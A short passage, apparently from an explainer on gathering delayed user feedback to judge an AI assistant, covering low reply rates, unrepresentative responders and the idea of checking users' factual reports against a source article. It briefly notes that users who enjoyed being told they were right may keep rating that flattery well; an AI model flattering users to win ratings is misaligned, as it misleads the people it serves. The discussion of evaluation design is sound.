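Late feedback also has drawbacks. If one user in 50 replies, collecting 4,900 comparisons means asking about 245,000 people, and those who reply may not be typical. After a week, a user may also have trouble saying which of many conversations helped. Waiting doesn't guarantee a sounder judgment either, since someone who enjoyed being told they were right may still enjoy it the next day. Asking users what happened might work better than asking for another rating. For example, a resident could say whether the summary had told them which wells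 were affected and whether the tap water was safe, and the developer could check those replies against the original article.
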